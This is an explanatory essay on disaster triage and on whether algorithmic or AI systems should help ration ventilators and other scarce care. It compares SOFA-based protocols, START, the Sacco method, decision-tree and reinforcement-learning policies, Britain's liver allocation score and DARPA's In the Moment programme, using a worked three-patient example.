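# Should AI Systems Help Allocate Scarce Lifesaving Resources in Disasters?

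## How lifesaving care is rationed in a disaster

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when doctors cannot treat them all at once. Emergency departments do it every day and treat the sickest first, so a patient with a heart attack goes ahead of one with a broken wrist. That order is easy to defend because everyone is eventually treated. In a pandemic, or after an earthquake or an attack, some patients may never be. A hospital with six free ventilators, the machines that breathe for people whose lungs have failed, may have ten patients who need one, and the four who go without will probably die. Treating the sickest first can then lead to more deaths, because the sickest patient may spend two weeks on a ventilator and die anyway while others with better odds die waiting for it.

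Governments and hospitals have written rules for rationing lifesaving care in a disaster, and most of the American ones score a patient's condition numerically. Any argument about whether AI systems should help rank patients starts from those rules, because doctors who follow a scoring rule already use a calculation to determine much of the order.

### From sickest first to most lives saved

Hospital planners distinguish three levels of strain: conventional, contingency and crisis. *Operationalizing Crisis Standards of Care* (Walsh and Chakravarti, 2021) explains that in a crisis, the aim of allocating resources shifts from meeting individual medical need to protecting the health of the whole community. This usually means doing the greatest good for the greatest number.

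The rules that then apply are officially called crisis standards of care. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2010) defines them as a substantial change in how hospitals operate and the care they can deliver, made necessary by a pervasive or catastrophic disaster and formally declared by a state government. The declaration gives doctors and hospitals specific legal powers and protections when they allocate scarce resources. The Institute of Medicine's later toolkit, *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), is slightly less strict, saying that crisis standards "usually follow" a declaration or some other recognition by the state.

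Idaho's September 2021 declaration allowing hospitals to ration care began with a request from St. Luke's, a hospital group, according to the state's Department of Health and Welfare. The department's director, Dave Jeppesen, convened an advisory committee on September 15. The committee found that hospitals had used up every contingency measure and recommended allowing rationing statewide, which Jeppesen did the next day. His decision did not require rationing, so a hospital that was still coping could carry on as before. The department warned patients that they might be treated in a converted conference room or in another state's hospital, and that a person likely to recover might get a ventilator before a person who was not.

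Inside the hospital, a triage officer makes the decision. The role is clearest in the model policy that Douglas White of the University of Pittsburgh and Bernard Lo released in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Suresh reported in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, an article for Pittsburgh's own hospital system, that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the framework or were doing so. In *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency*, White and Lo (2020) want the officer to be a senior critical care or emergency physician who is not treating any of the patients concerned. Their reasons are the usual ones, that this separation makes the decision more objective and spares the bedside doctor from acting both for and against the same patient.

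The officer scores every patient who needs the resource, ideally within 90 minutes, and may not apply any principle that isn't in the policy. Patients receive ventilators for a trial period, and if others are waiting, the officer takes the ventilator from any patient who deteriorates substantially. Families can appeal an initial decision only on the grounds that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tiebreaker. They can appeal a withdrawal to an independent committee of at least three people, which decides by majority. In neither case can they challenge the framework itself.

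### Sorting in the field

Responders at the scene of a bombing or a train crash don't have blood tests or an hour and a half to assess victims. In 1983, staff of a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised a simpler method called START (simple triage and rapid treatment), which American responders still use widely. The version on the US Department of Health and Human Services page *START Adult Triage Algorithm* sorts victims into four colour-coded groups by signs that a responder can check without equipment.

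1. The responder calls on everyone who can walk to move to a set place. These people get a green tag, for minor injuries.
2. The responder then goes to each person still lying there and looks for breathing. If there is none, the responder opens the airway. A person who still does not breathe gets a black tag; a person who starts breathing gets a red one, for immediate treatment.
3. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute gets a red tag.
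4. The responder feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses a fingertip and watches the colour return. With no pulse, or a refill slower than two seconds, the tag is red.
5. The responder gives a simple order, such as to squeeze a hand. A person who cannot obey gets a red tag, and a person who can gets a yellow one: the injuries may be serious, but transport can wait.

The black tag, which already departs from treating the sickest first, covers people who are unlikely to survive given their injuries, the care available, or both. HHS asks that they receive pain relief.

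START sorts patients into colour categories but does not rank the people within a colour, and its steps are the same for five victims as for five hundred. It also often puts too many patients in red. A responder who has handed out twelve red tags and has two ambulances must choose among the twelve by some other means.

### From organ failure to a priority score

Most hospital protocols for allocating scarce care start from the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score. It covers the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Each of the six gets from 0 points (working normally) to 4 (failing badly), so the total runs from 0 to 24. For the kidneys, clinicians measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. One hospital policy, *Allocation of Scarce Resources During Public Health Emergency*, gives one point for a creatinine level of 1.2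 to 1.9 milligrams per decilitre, two for 2.0 to 3.4, three for 3.5 to 4.9, and four for above 5. Patients who have stopped producing urine also get four points.

Walsh and Chakravarti report that 58% of US state protocols used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, and that in a separate review, more than half of published protocols excluded patients who scored above 11 from critical care. Nobody had validated the score for rationing, and it poorly predicted which ventilated COVID-19 patients would die.

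White and Lo convert a patient's SOFA score into one to four points, then add points for other illness. A patient with a major condition that shortens life, such as moderate Alzheimer's disease or moderately severe chronic lung disease, gets two more points. A patient whose condition will probably cause death within a year, such as a cancer that doctors are treating only to relieve symptoms, gets four more. The total is a priority score from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest scores go first. The policy bars nobody outright. At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers review the supply and decide how far down the list they can offer treatment.

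The SOFA cut-offs vary from place to place. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports that Massachusetts kept the Pittsburgh design but changed the cut-offs. The simulation study *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* lists the cut-offs for Maryland and New York. New York has three tiers, while the others have four.

| Protocol | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
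|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2020 | SOFA under 6 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
| Massachusetts | under 6 | 6–9 | 10–12 | over 12 |
| Maryland, 2021 | 8 or less | 9–11 | 12–14 | over 14 |
| New York, 2015 (tiers) | 7 or less | 8–11 | 12 or more | none |

Pittsburgh revised its own policy within thirteen months. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) drops SOFA, partly because of evidence that it overstated the risk of death for Black patients. It instead uses four bands of predicted risk of dying in hospital (under 25%, 25 to 49%, 50 to 75%, and over 75%). It also removes the two-point tier for major illness, so a patient with three years to live now ranks level with one who has thirty. The policy adds two one-point deductions, which move patients up the list. One is for frontline essential workers, and the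 other is for residents of the most deprived neighbourhoods, identified by home address with a public measure called the Area Deprivation Index.

### Three patients and one ventilator

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, Daniel and Maya all need the only available ventilator, and each will die without it.

Ruth is 71 and retired. She has class III heart failure, so even light activity exhausts her, but her other organs are still working and her SOFA score is 5. With the ventilator, her risk of dying in hospital is 20%. Daniel is 52, works from home and was healthy until last week. His SOFA score is 7 and his risk is 35%. Maya is 24, was also healthy before, and works the till in a grocery shop. Her SOFA score is 10 and her risk is 60%. Only Maya lives in one of the most deprived neighbourhoods in the country.

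| Rule | Ruth | Daniel | Maya | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh SOFA bands alone | 1 | 2 | 3 | Ruth |
| Bands plus comorbidity (2020) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | 3 | Daniel |
| Youngest first | 71 | 52 | 24 | Maya |
| Lottery | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | Chance decides |

None of these rules contains a mistake. They serve different aims, and four aims recur throughout the literature:

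- Lives: get as many people as possible out of hospital alive.
- Life-years: count how long each survivor can expect to live as well.
- Equal chances: everyone who needs the resource has the same claim to it.
- Priority to the worst off: help first whoever stands to lose most or has had least.

If the aim is to save the most lives, the ventilator goes to Ruth, who has the best chance of surviving. If the aim is to give everyone an equal chance, a lottery decides. The Pittsburgh policies favour Maya because they count the young as worst off, on the grounds that young people have had the least opportunity to live through life's stages. The everyday rule of treating the sickest first also favours Maya.

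White and Lo name saving life-years as a goal, and their comorbidity points are meant to serve it, but the points can give a different result from a strict count of life-years. Suppose that Ruth would live 5 more years if she survived, Daniel 28 and Maya 57. Multiplying each figure by the chance of survival gives 4 expected years for Ruth, about 18 for Daniel and about 23 for Maya. Maya would get priority under a strict count, but Daniel gets it under the points, which are a rough approximation that staff can work out quickly in an emergency.

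Smaller choices affect who gets the ventilator just as much. White and Lo consider it reasonable for a hospital either to use the raw score or to sort patients into three colour groups. Their top group covers scores 1 to 3, so it includes all three patients. Age is the first tiebreaker, so the ventilator goes to Maya instead of Daniel. Massachusetts limited its top group to scores 1 and 2, so only Daniel is in it. Under the New York and Maryland bands, Ruth and Daniel tie for first place and a lottery decides between them. They tie because Maryland adds points only for illness likely to kill within a year, and Ruth's heart failure is not that severe. Under Pittsburgh's 2021 revision, Ruth keeps her one point, while deductions for Maya's job and address lower her score from three to one, so the two tie and Maya wins on age.

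### Four things that go by the name of AI

Proposals to let a machine help with this ranking refer to four quite different kinds of system.

A fixed score adds up points that experts chose. SOFA is one, and any nurse with Maya's chart and the scoring table will get 10. SOFA belongs in this discussion, though many people would not call it AI, because it already does the job that more elaborate systems would take over and because the usual complaints about algorithms apply to it too.

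A learned model is a predictor fitted to the records of past patients. Like a fixed score, it produces a number, usually a probability of death, but its weights come from those records. The line between the two is blurry in practice. Pittsburgh's 2021 revision suggests using LAPS2 to predict hospital survival, and researchers fitted that score's weights to hospital records, so by this definition it is a learned model, though a modest one. Neither allocates anything by itself. If a model predicts that Ruth has a 20% risk of dying, someone still has to decide whether low risk should put her first.

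An allocation policy is a complete rule that determines who gets the resource, given everyone waiting and everyone already using it. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing such policies on the records of 2,365 patients whom one New York City health system put on ventilators in spring 2020. The system owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, and in the simulation rationing starts once patients occupy 95% of them. Each simulated morning, the program assigns ventilators and, under the protocols that allow it, can withdraw them from patients already using them. The team ran eight human-written policies 10,000 times each, including a lottery and first-come, first-served. An optimised policy is instead found by a computer, which searches possible rules for the one that scores best on an aim that people have set.

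A language model is a general-purpose system that reads and writes text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. A doctor could give it the notes on all three patients and ask who should get the ventilator, and it would answer with reasons. It doesn't need a points table or an agreed aim, so it is the most flexible of the four and the hardest to predict.

According to ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service for disaster planners, most states had a crisis plan when the COVID-19 pandemic began, many of the plans focused on ventilators, and most relied largely on SOFA, a fixed score. Some written plans included learned models, such as LAPS2 in Pittsburgh. Walsh and colleagues tested their policies only afterwards, on old records. Language models came too late to play a role, since ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022.

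### Protocols on paper and protocols in force

The fixed scores were used to rank fewer patients than the number of protocols suggests. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found 26 public state ventilator protocols as of May 2020. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (Ennis, Riggan and colleagues, 2023) searched 52 jurisdictions (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico) and found 32 with step-by-step instructions. Of those 32, 20 listed illnesses that would count against a patient, and 21 asked the triage officer to estimate survival after discharge, over periods from six months to five years or more. States kept these provisions even though federal civil rights officials had told them to leave out long-term survival. The thresholds differed widely. Oklahoma lowered a patient's priority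 starting at class II heart failure and New Mexico only at class IV, so Ruth would lose priority in Oklahoma but not in New Mexico.

Few states activated their crisis standards of care during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*, from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, lists two official activations in 2020, in Arizona and New Mexico. New Mexico's began on December 10, 2020, and a second order there ran from October 25 to November 17, 2021 (Network for Public Health Law, 2022). Idaho activated its standards in the north on September 6, 2021, and statewide ten days later. It activated them again in January 2022 for three southern health districts (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, *Idaho activates crisis standards of care in three health districts*, 2022). Alaska activated its standards for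 20 named facilities on October 2, 2021 (Alaska Department of Health and Social Services, *Alaska activates the State's Crisis Standards of Care*, 2021).

A state could activate crisis standards of care without any hospital ranking patients. After Arizona's declaration, a spokeswoman for Banner Health, a large hospital group, told the local news outlet Your Valley that Banner had capacity and was not triaging. In spring 2021, a critical care physician wrote in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores* that no hospital had yet had to deploy its crisis standards, although two states had declared them by then. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* describes two Miami hospitals that calculated priority scores every day for some weeks in the summer of 2020, but they did so to test whether their policy was workable.

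The clearest case of real rationing under a protocol was at Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage. In September 2021, *Alaska, Idaho using crisis standards of care over COVID-19*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quoted a statement that the hospital was rationing treatments including dialysis and specialised ventilator support. *Crisis standards of care are now active for 20 health care facilities* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) described the rationing as occasional and said an internal triage team applied state guidelines.

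Elsewhere, doctors rationed care without using formal triage procedures. *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (Butler, Wightman and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in California, Idaho, Minnesota and Texas about the pandemic's second year. Most said that official declarations had changed little at the bedside. Only four of the 23 were from Idaho, and recruitment was partly by word of mouth, so the interviews cannot show how common this was, but they do show how it happened. One Idaho clinician said that the hospital never activated its triage committee, and that beds went first-come, first-served or to whoever happened to phone when one opened. Under first-come, first-served, Ruth's heart and Maya's age would not have counted, only when each arrived. A Minnesota clinician with two patients waiting for one place in a long-term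 care hospital sent the patient of about 50 rather than the 80-year-old, by the clinician's own account without much thought. Another Idaho clinician, trying to work out how to save the most lives, found that no scoring system there addressed the fact that a less ill patient in a small hospital four hours away could be in more danger than a sicker one already down the hall.

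## The case for letting a data-driven rule set the order

When a hospital bed in Idaho went to whoever happened to phone as it opened, chance set an order that nobody had chosen or could have defended to the next caller's family. Supporters of a data-driven rule want to replace chance with a procedure. A state or hospital would agree on an aim before the disaster, and analysts would then search the records of past patients for the rule that best serves it. During the surge, the triage officer would check the inputs and follow the result.

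A fixed rule is appealing partly because it is consistent. HMP Global Learning Network, a trade publisher, describes an exercise in which several groups ranked the same casualties. One group sent patients 22 and 30 out first, while the others left them until last or next to last. A fixed rule gives two patients with the same chart the same place in the queue, whoever is on shift. A computer can apply it to a whole hospital in seconds, and no doctor has to decide against a patient they have been treating for a week. The public can also read the rule beforehand and object to it. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) consider this essential in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, because ethicists disagree about whether factors such as age should count at all.

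The strongest argument for a rule is that it can save lives. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* calculates the effect of a French protocol that sorts patients into classes on admission and again around day 10. Among 225 patients, refusing or stopping intensive care for the lowest class would have caused 32 avoidable deaths. It would also have freed 1,225 days of intensive care, enough to treat 92 more patients from the top two classes, 60 of whom would have lived. The net gain is 28 lives, but anyone who defends such a rule has to accept the 32 deaths.

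Existing rules are not very consistent, though. In *Winning the Lottery*, Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025) applied six American protocols from 2020 to nine hypothetical patients who all needed one of three available ventilators.

| Protocol | Who gets the three ventilators |
|---|---|
| Maryland | Firefighter, 28; pregnant woman, 27; man of 40 with metastatic cancer |
| Pittsburgh | Firefighter, 28; man of 50 with high blood pressure; man of 92 with dementia |
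| Baptist Health, Florida | The same three as Pittsburgh |
| New York | Firefighter, 28; man of 92 with dementia; man of 57 with late-stage multiple sclerosis |
| California | Firefighter, 28; pregnant woman, 27; nurse of 45 with a SOFA score of 14 |
| Nebraska | Several patients tie, with no instructions for choosing |

Sohmer and colleagues conclude that no two protocols gave the same allocation, although their results list the same three patients for Pittsburgh and Baptist Health. The man with multiple sclerosis has the healthiest organs of the nine patients, and he gets a ventilator in New York but not in Florida. Supporters of rules can answer that the cause is a written exclusion, which anyone can find and campaign against. Sohmer and colleagues call for one federal standard, but that standard would still need criteria. Experts wrote these protocols largely without outcome data, and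 the designers of data-driven rules think they can do better.

### Planning for the whole group

The Sacco Triage Method is for victims waiting at the scene for transport. The mathematician William Sacco and colleagues conceived it shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It combines three kinds of information, which *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) sets out for soldiers and others of their age.

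1. Survival odds. A responder gives each victim 0 to 4 points for breathing rate, for pulse and for best movement in response to a command or to pain. The total runs from 0 (no response) to 12 (normal). A curve fitted to Pennsylvania trauma records converts it into a chance of survival.
2. Expected deterioration. Records don't show what happens to people who lie untreated for hours, so 11 trauma specialists estimated how each score would change every half hour. They then saw one another's anonymous estimates and reasons and tried again, and the team took the median.
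3. Transport. The dispatcher enters how many victims can leave in each half hour.

A linear programme, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, then sets the order. Let x(s,t) be the number of victims with first score s who leave in period t, and P(s,t) their chance of survival if they leave then. There are n(s) victims with score s, and R(t) places in period t. The programme solves:

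maximise Σₛ Σₜ P(s,t) · x(s,t)

subject to Σₛ x(s,t) ≤ R(t) in every period, Σₜ x(s,t) ≤ n(s) for every score, and x(s,t) ≥ 0.

A case with three victims shows why this differs from ranking people by risk. Suppose they have gunshot wounds and scores of 8, 7 and 4, and one can leave every half hour. The study's survival and deterioration estimates give these chances:

| First score | Leaves now | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
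|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

Taking the best odds first (8, then 7, then 4) gives 0.71 + 0.23 + 0.018, or about 0.96 expected survivors. Taking the worst odds first (4, 7, 8) gives 0.13 + 0.23 + 0.71 = 1.07. The best of the six possible orders is 7, 4, 8, which gives 0.54 + 0.036 + 0.71, or about 1.29, a third more than best-odds-first. No ranking by risk in either direction would produce this order. It works best because the victim with a score of 7 loses more than half of their chance of survival in the first 30 minutes, while the victim with an 8 can wait an hour without losing any.

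Medics without a computer can get most of this benefit from a printed list that puts the fastest-falling scores first. For gunshot victims 90 minutes from hospital, the list starts with scores of 7, 6 and 5. If victims are still waiting in the third half hour, it starts with 8 and 9.

Navin and colleagues simulated incidents with 60 victims and compared the Sacco method with START, the colour-tag system. With an even mix of severe and moderate injuries and 20 places available every half hour, they expected 17 survivors under the Sacco method and 10.5 to 12.2 under START, depending on who went first within each colour. With only six places every half hour, they expected 11.2 survivors under the Sacco method and 0.8 to 4.3 under START.

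Those margins are somewhat doubtful. The simulations scored both methods with the same survival and deterioration estimates that the linear programme uses in its optimisation, so START could not have scored higher, and the size of the gap depends on guesses by 11 experts. The finding that START does worse is more reliable. *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents* used a different mathematical model, which also allowed for limited resources and falling survival odds, and the resulting policy beat START in every scenario.

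Responders may still not want a data-driven rule. According to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, ambulance crews in an exercise with actors and mannequins scored 91.7% of victims correctly with the Sacco method and 71.0% with START. But they preferred START, and wrongly believed it was faster and more accurate.

### A decision tree for ventilators

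A patient may need a ventilator for weeks, and the hospital can reconsider the decision as the patient's condition changes, whereas a victim leaves a disaster scene only once. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore used a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability that a patient moves from one state of health to another depends only on the current state and the action taken.

1. They set three decision points: when the patient first needs the ventilator, and after 48 and 120 hours on it. New York's guideline uses the same times.
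2. They described each patient by SOFA score and by whether it had risen or fallen since the last decision. Some versions added age or other illnesses.
3. From hospital records, they estimated how often patients in each state improved, worsened, died or went home.
4. They put a cost on each ending, 100 for a death and 1 for a survival, and raised it by 10% for each further period on the ventilator. The shortage enters the model only through these costs.
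5. They worked backwards from the last decision, choosing at each point the action with the lowest expected cost from there on.

In notation, the lowest expected cost v for a patient in state s at decision t is

v(t,s) = minₐ [ c(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) · v(t+1,s′) ]

where a is either keeping or excluding the patient, c is the immediate cost, and s′ runs over the states the patient might be in next. Solving this freely gives a separate instruction for every state, which staff would struggle to follow or explain. Grand-Clément and colleagues instead required each step to be a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, with the same action for everyone who ends on the same branch.

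The tree that uses only SOFA excludes patients who score 11 or more at the start, or 10 or more at a later check. Ruth, Daniel and Maya, with scores of 5, 7 and 10, would all pass the first check, so the tree would not determine which of them should get the only ventilator. Maya could get it and then lose it two days later if her score was still 10.

The team tested the tree on 807 COVID-19 patients whom three Bronx hospitals put on ventilators in spring 2020. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, but 543 of the patients died. The simulation cut the supply to 180 ventilators, though as many as 253 had been in use at once, and assumed that 99% of excluded patients would die.

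| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths above 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First-come, first-served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Decision tree, SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best policy without the tree requirement | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree prevents about a fifth of the deaths that the shortage would cause under New York's rule. Requiring a rule that people can read leads to between five and six more deaths, which seems a modest loss in return for being able to debate the rule.

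A random choice would have done better than New York's guideline at the start. More than 40% of the patients the guideline turned away at that stage would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients. Giving the tree data on other illnesses made little difference, and adding age increased deaths because the tree then excluded more people.

If an excluded patient dies, the model divides the weight of the death by 1.5, so it counts for 67 instead of 100. The team found that performance stayed stable when they varied this number over a wide range, but the number is a moral judgement, and a public debate about the tree alone would never address it.

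### A policy learned by trial and error

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, a 2025 paper by Li, Mao and colleagues at the international AI conference IJCAI, replaces the readable tree with a neural network that evaluates all the patients together. In reinforcement learning, a program tries decisions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more reward.

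The state is a daily snapshot of the hospital: 38 facts about each patient, who is on a ventilator, and how many patients of each of four racial and ethnic groups have arrived and received one so far. The action is the day's allocation. In the main experiment, patients keep a ventilator until they no longer need it or die, and in a second one the program reassigns every ventilator each day. The reward can be written roughly as

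reward = patients discharged alive − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × racial gap

where the racial gap is zero if each group's share of the ventilators matches its share of the arrivals.

With 100 beds, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to give or deny each patient a ventilator, far too many to compare. The network instead estimates the future reward of giving each patient a ventilator and of not giving one, and the available ventilators go to the patients with the largest differences between the two. Because the network processes all the patients together, its estimate for one can depend on who else needs a ventilator.

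The records cover 11,773 intensive care admissions at the Northwestern Medicine hospital system from March 2020 to January 2023. The team trained the network on the earlier admissions and tested it on 5,271 later ones, with 40 ventilators available when peak need was 85. The table shows survivors as a percentage of those who would have lived with no shortage. The results for daily reassignment come from a longer version of the paper by Li, Mao and colleagues (2023).

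| Rule | Survivors, ventilators kept | Survivors, reassigned daily | Lowest group's access as % of highest (ventilators kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 83.1 | 96.9 |
| Grand-Clément tree | 76.2 | not tested | 94.4 |
| Youngest first | 77.2 | 81.4 | 86.4 |
| SOFA tiers | 80.9 | 87.9 | 92.4 |
| SOFA plus illness and age | 82.0 | 88.5 | 90.7 |
| Learned, no racial term | 84.8 | 90.4 | 86.9 |
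| Learned, with racial term | 85.4 | 90.5 | 95.2 |

The learned policy performs best in both settings. Without the racial term, it gave ventilators to 72% of the Black patients and 84% of the white patients who needed one. With the term, the figures were 80% and 83%, and survival did not fall. The test also used a level of shortage at which the choice of rule matters a great deal. The corrected figures in *Correction* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) show that protocols differ most when there is about half a bed per patient.

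But taking ventilators back from patients to reassign them matters more than using the neural network. The ordinary points system with daily reassignment saves more people (88.5) than the learned policy without reassignment (85.4). A hospital could adopt daily reassignment without AI, if its staff and the public could accept the withdrawals.

Planning for the group also adds less here than in the three-victim example. When Li and colleagues trained a network on one patient at a time, without the racial term, it reached 83.4, only 1.4 points below the version trained on all patients together. This is probably because anyone refused a ventilator in their simulator dies immediately, so no patient can safely wait, as the victim with a score of 8 could.

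The Grand-Clément tree did barely better than a lottery, which suggests that a data-driven rule needs records from patients like those it will rank. The tree was built from data on COVID-19 patients in the Bronx, but only 12% of the Northwestern patients had COVID-19. Its designers had warned that it would need retraining for each new patient population. At the start of a new epidemic, the records needed for that don't exist yet. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on only the first three months of the pandemic scored 83.7, still better than the existing protocols. Training on early data would help in a long pandemic but not after an earthquake.

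### An algorithm that already allocates livers

Britain has used a calculated ranking to allocate a scarce lifesaving resource since 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, replaced regional matching with a single national list for adults who need a liver from a deceased donor (*National Liver Offering Scheme*). It expected the change to add years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

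The list is reordered for each donated liver. A computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every suitable patient, using information about the donor and about the patient, such as the patient's age, blood tests and time on the list. PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, told patients that this was more detailed than the previous score. The score is essentially how long the patient would live over the next five years with this liver, minus how long they would live without it. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. The British Liver Trust explains that doctors still decide whether the liver is suitable.

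The score's own benefit is hard to isolate, because national sharing began at the same time and the pandemic followed within two years. During the pandemic, the only real disaster since the scheme began, its managers loosened the algorithm's control over who got a liver. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring report, officials agreed on 27 March 2020 that a hospital offered a liver for a named patient could consider any of its patients. Strict offers to named patients resumed on 9 July.

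The main complaint concerns the five-year limit. In an invented example, a woman of 30 would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a benefit of 1.2 years. A man of 62 would live 1.5 years without one and 4.2 with one, a benefit of 2.7. He gets the liver, even if she would have lived another 40 years with it. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. It argues that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people and asks for more weight on the years beyond it. The choice between counting lives and counting life-years was thus made because data were missing, although it is a moral question that people would normally want to debate.

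The scheme's managers updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 and later set up a formal review. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, which looks ahead to 2026, reports that the review committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would oversee implementation. Supporters of rules can fairly cite this as evidence that their system works, since patients identified a specific number in the formula and got a review. But seven years passed between the scheme's launch and the patient groups' response, which is slow when a ventilator shortage may last six weeks.

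### The outcomes nobody observed

The liver scheme has an advantage over ventilator rules because some patients on its list never get a liver, and researchers can see from the records how long they lived. Nearly everyone in the ventilator studies received a ventilator. Walsh and colleagues see this near-universal treatment as partly a strength, because researchers know what happened on the ventilator even to patients whom a protocol would have refused. But researchers in every study had to assume what would have happened to those patients without one.

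Li and colleagues assume in their main results that all refused patients die. Walsh and colleagues do the same, but also run alternatives in which 70% or 90% of the refused patients who survived in reality die. Grand-Clément and colleagues use a single probability of death. Their medical collaborators thought 0.90 or 0.95 reasonable, and the published comparison uses 0.99. The assumed death rate affects how much a better rule helps. When Li and colleagues lowered it from 100% to 10%, the learned policy's lead over the points system shrank from 2.1 percentage points to 0.2.

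A ventilator's benefit to a patient is the chance of survival with it minus the chance without it. In the simulation by Grand-Clément and colleagues, a patient with chance S of surviving on the ventilator has chance (1 − p) × S without it, and p is the same for everyone. The benefit is therefore p × S, so the patient with the highest S benefits most whatever the value of p. Running the simulation with different values of p cannot reveal whether a rule favours people who would have recovered anyway.

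The example of Ruth, Daniel and Maya assumed that all three would die without the ventilator. Suppose instead that Ruth had a 50% chance of surviving on an oxygen mask, Daniel 10% and Maya none. If their chances on the ventilator are still 80%, 65% and 40%, the ventilator adds 30 percentage points for Ruth, 55 for Daniel and 40 for Maya. Ruth now has the least to gain, although the SOFA bands put her first. The same doubt applies to the French estimate. The gain disappears if 28 of the 60 people counted as rescued would have lived without intensive care, but it grows if some of the 32 who lost care would have survived without it.

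The evidence for these rules is therefore strongest for patients who would almost certainly die without the machine, and weaker for intensive care beds or for patients who might manage on oxygen. Walsh and colleagues consider real-world experiments with crisis rules unethical, so researchers have to rely on simulation. One possible exception is New York's guideline, which, as they simulate it, breaks ties at random. If a hospital ever had to use such a lottery and recorded what happened to both the patients who won and those who lost, researchers could compare the two groups fairly without having set up an experiment.

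## The case for a system that decides as a trusted medic would

A hospital that adopts a rule has to decide in advance what the rule should achieve, but experienced doctors can disagree about whether Ruth, Daniel or Maya should get the ventilator without any of the doctors being mistaken. In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, deals with disagreements like this. Its premise is that when no answer is simply right, a system should follow the priorities of the person who hands over the decision, and that this will make people more willing to do so.

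DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for proposals that launched the programme, starts from a problem with testing. Engineers usually test an AI system against known answers, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Triage dilemmas have no agreed answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate. DARPA proposes that a commander could instead rely on a system because it resembles someone the commander already trusts.

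The call gives two examples. In one, soldiers with little medical training might have to sort casualties far from any hospital, using software modelled on a group of carefully chosen experts. In the other, a colonel who trained as a trauma surgeon might run a combat hospital with software tuned to that colonel alone. The colonel would probably have to answer for the software's decisions, and so has good reason to want them to match the colonel's own. In both examples the software acts without a person approving each decision. People who want AI only as an adviser reject this loss of control.

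Doctors already delegate in a similar way. A surgeon who needs cover for the night wants someone competent, and among competent colleagues will probably prefer one whose judgement is familiar. In the Moment studies that preference, leaving competence aside. The approach also avoids a weakness of fixed rules, whose priorities stay the same in the software even when a commander's instructions change from one operation to the next.

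### Measuring a medic's priorities

The programme breaks a medic's priorities down into attributes. The main evaluation, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues present in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- Merit focus: how far the medic ranks patients by whether they were to blame for what happened.
- Affiliation focus: how far the medic favours patients from the medic's own military unit.
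- Personal safety: how far the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger during triage.
- Search or stay: how readily the medic leaves current patients to look for others in a mass casualty incident.

Researchers measure these with forced-choice scenarios, in which the medic must pick one of a few options. A medic might treat a soldier from their own unit first for many reasons, so researchers look for a pattern across several scenarios rather than relying on a single answer.

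In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe each attribute as a probability distribution rather than a single number, to record both a medic's usual leaning and how much it varies. They compare the medic's distribution with the system's using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Their early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per scenario. Medics have limited time, so the team asked far fewer and smoothed the results statistically.

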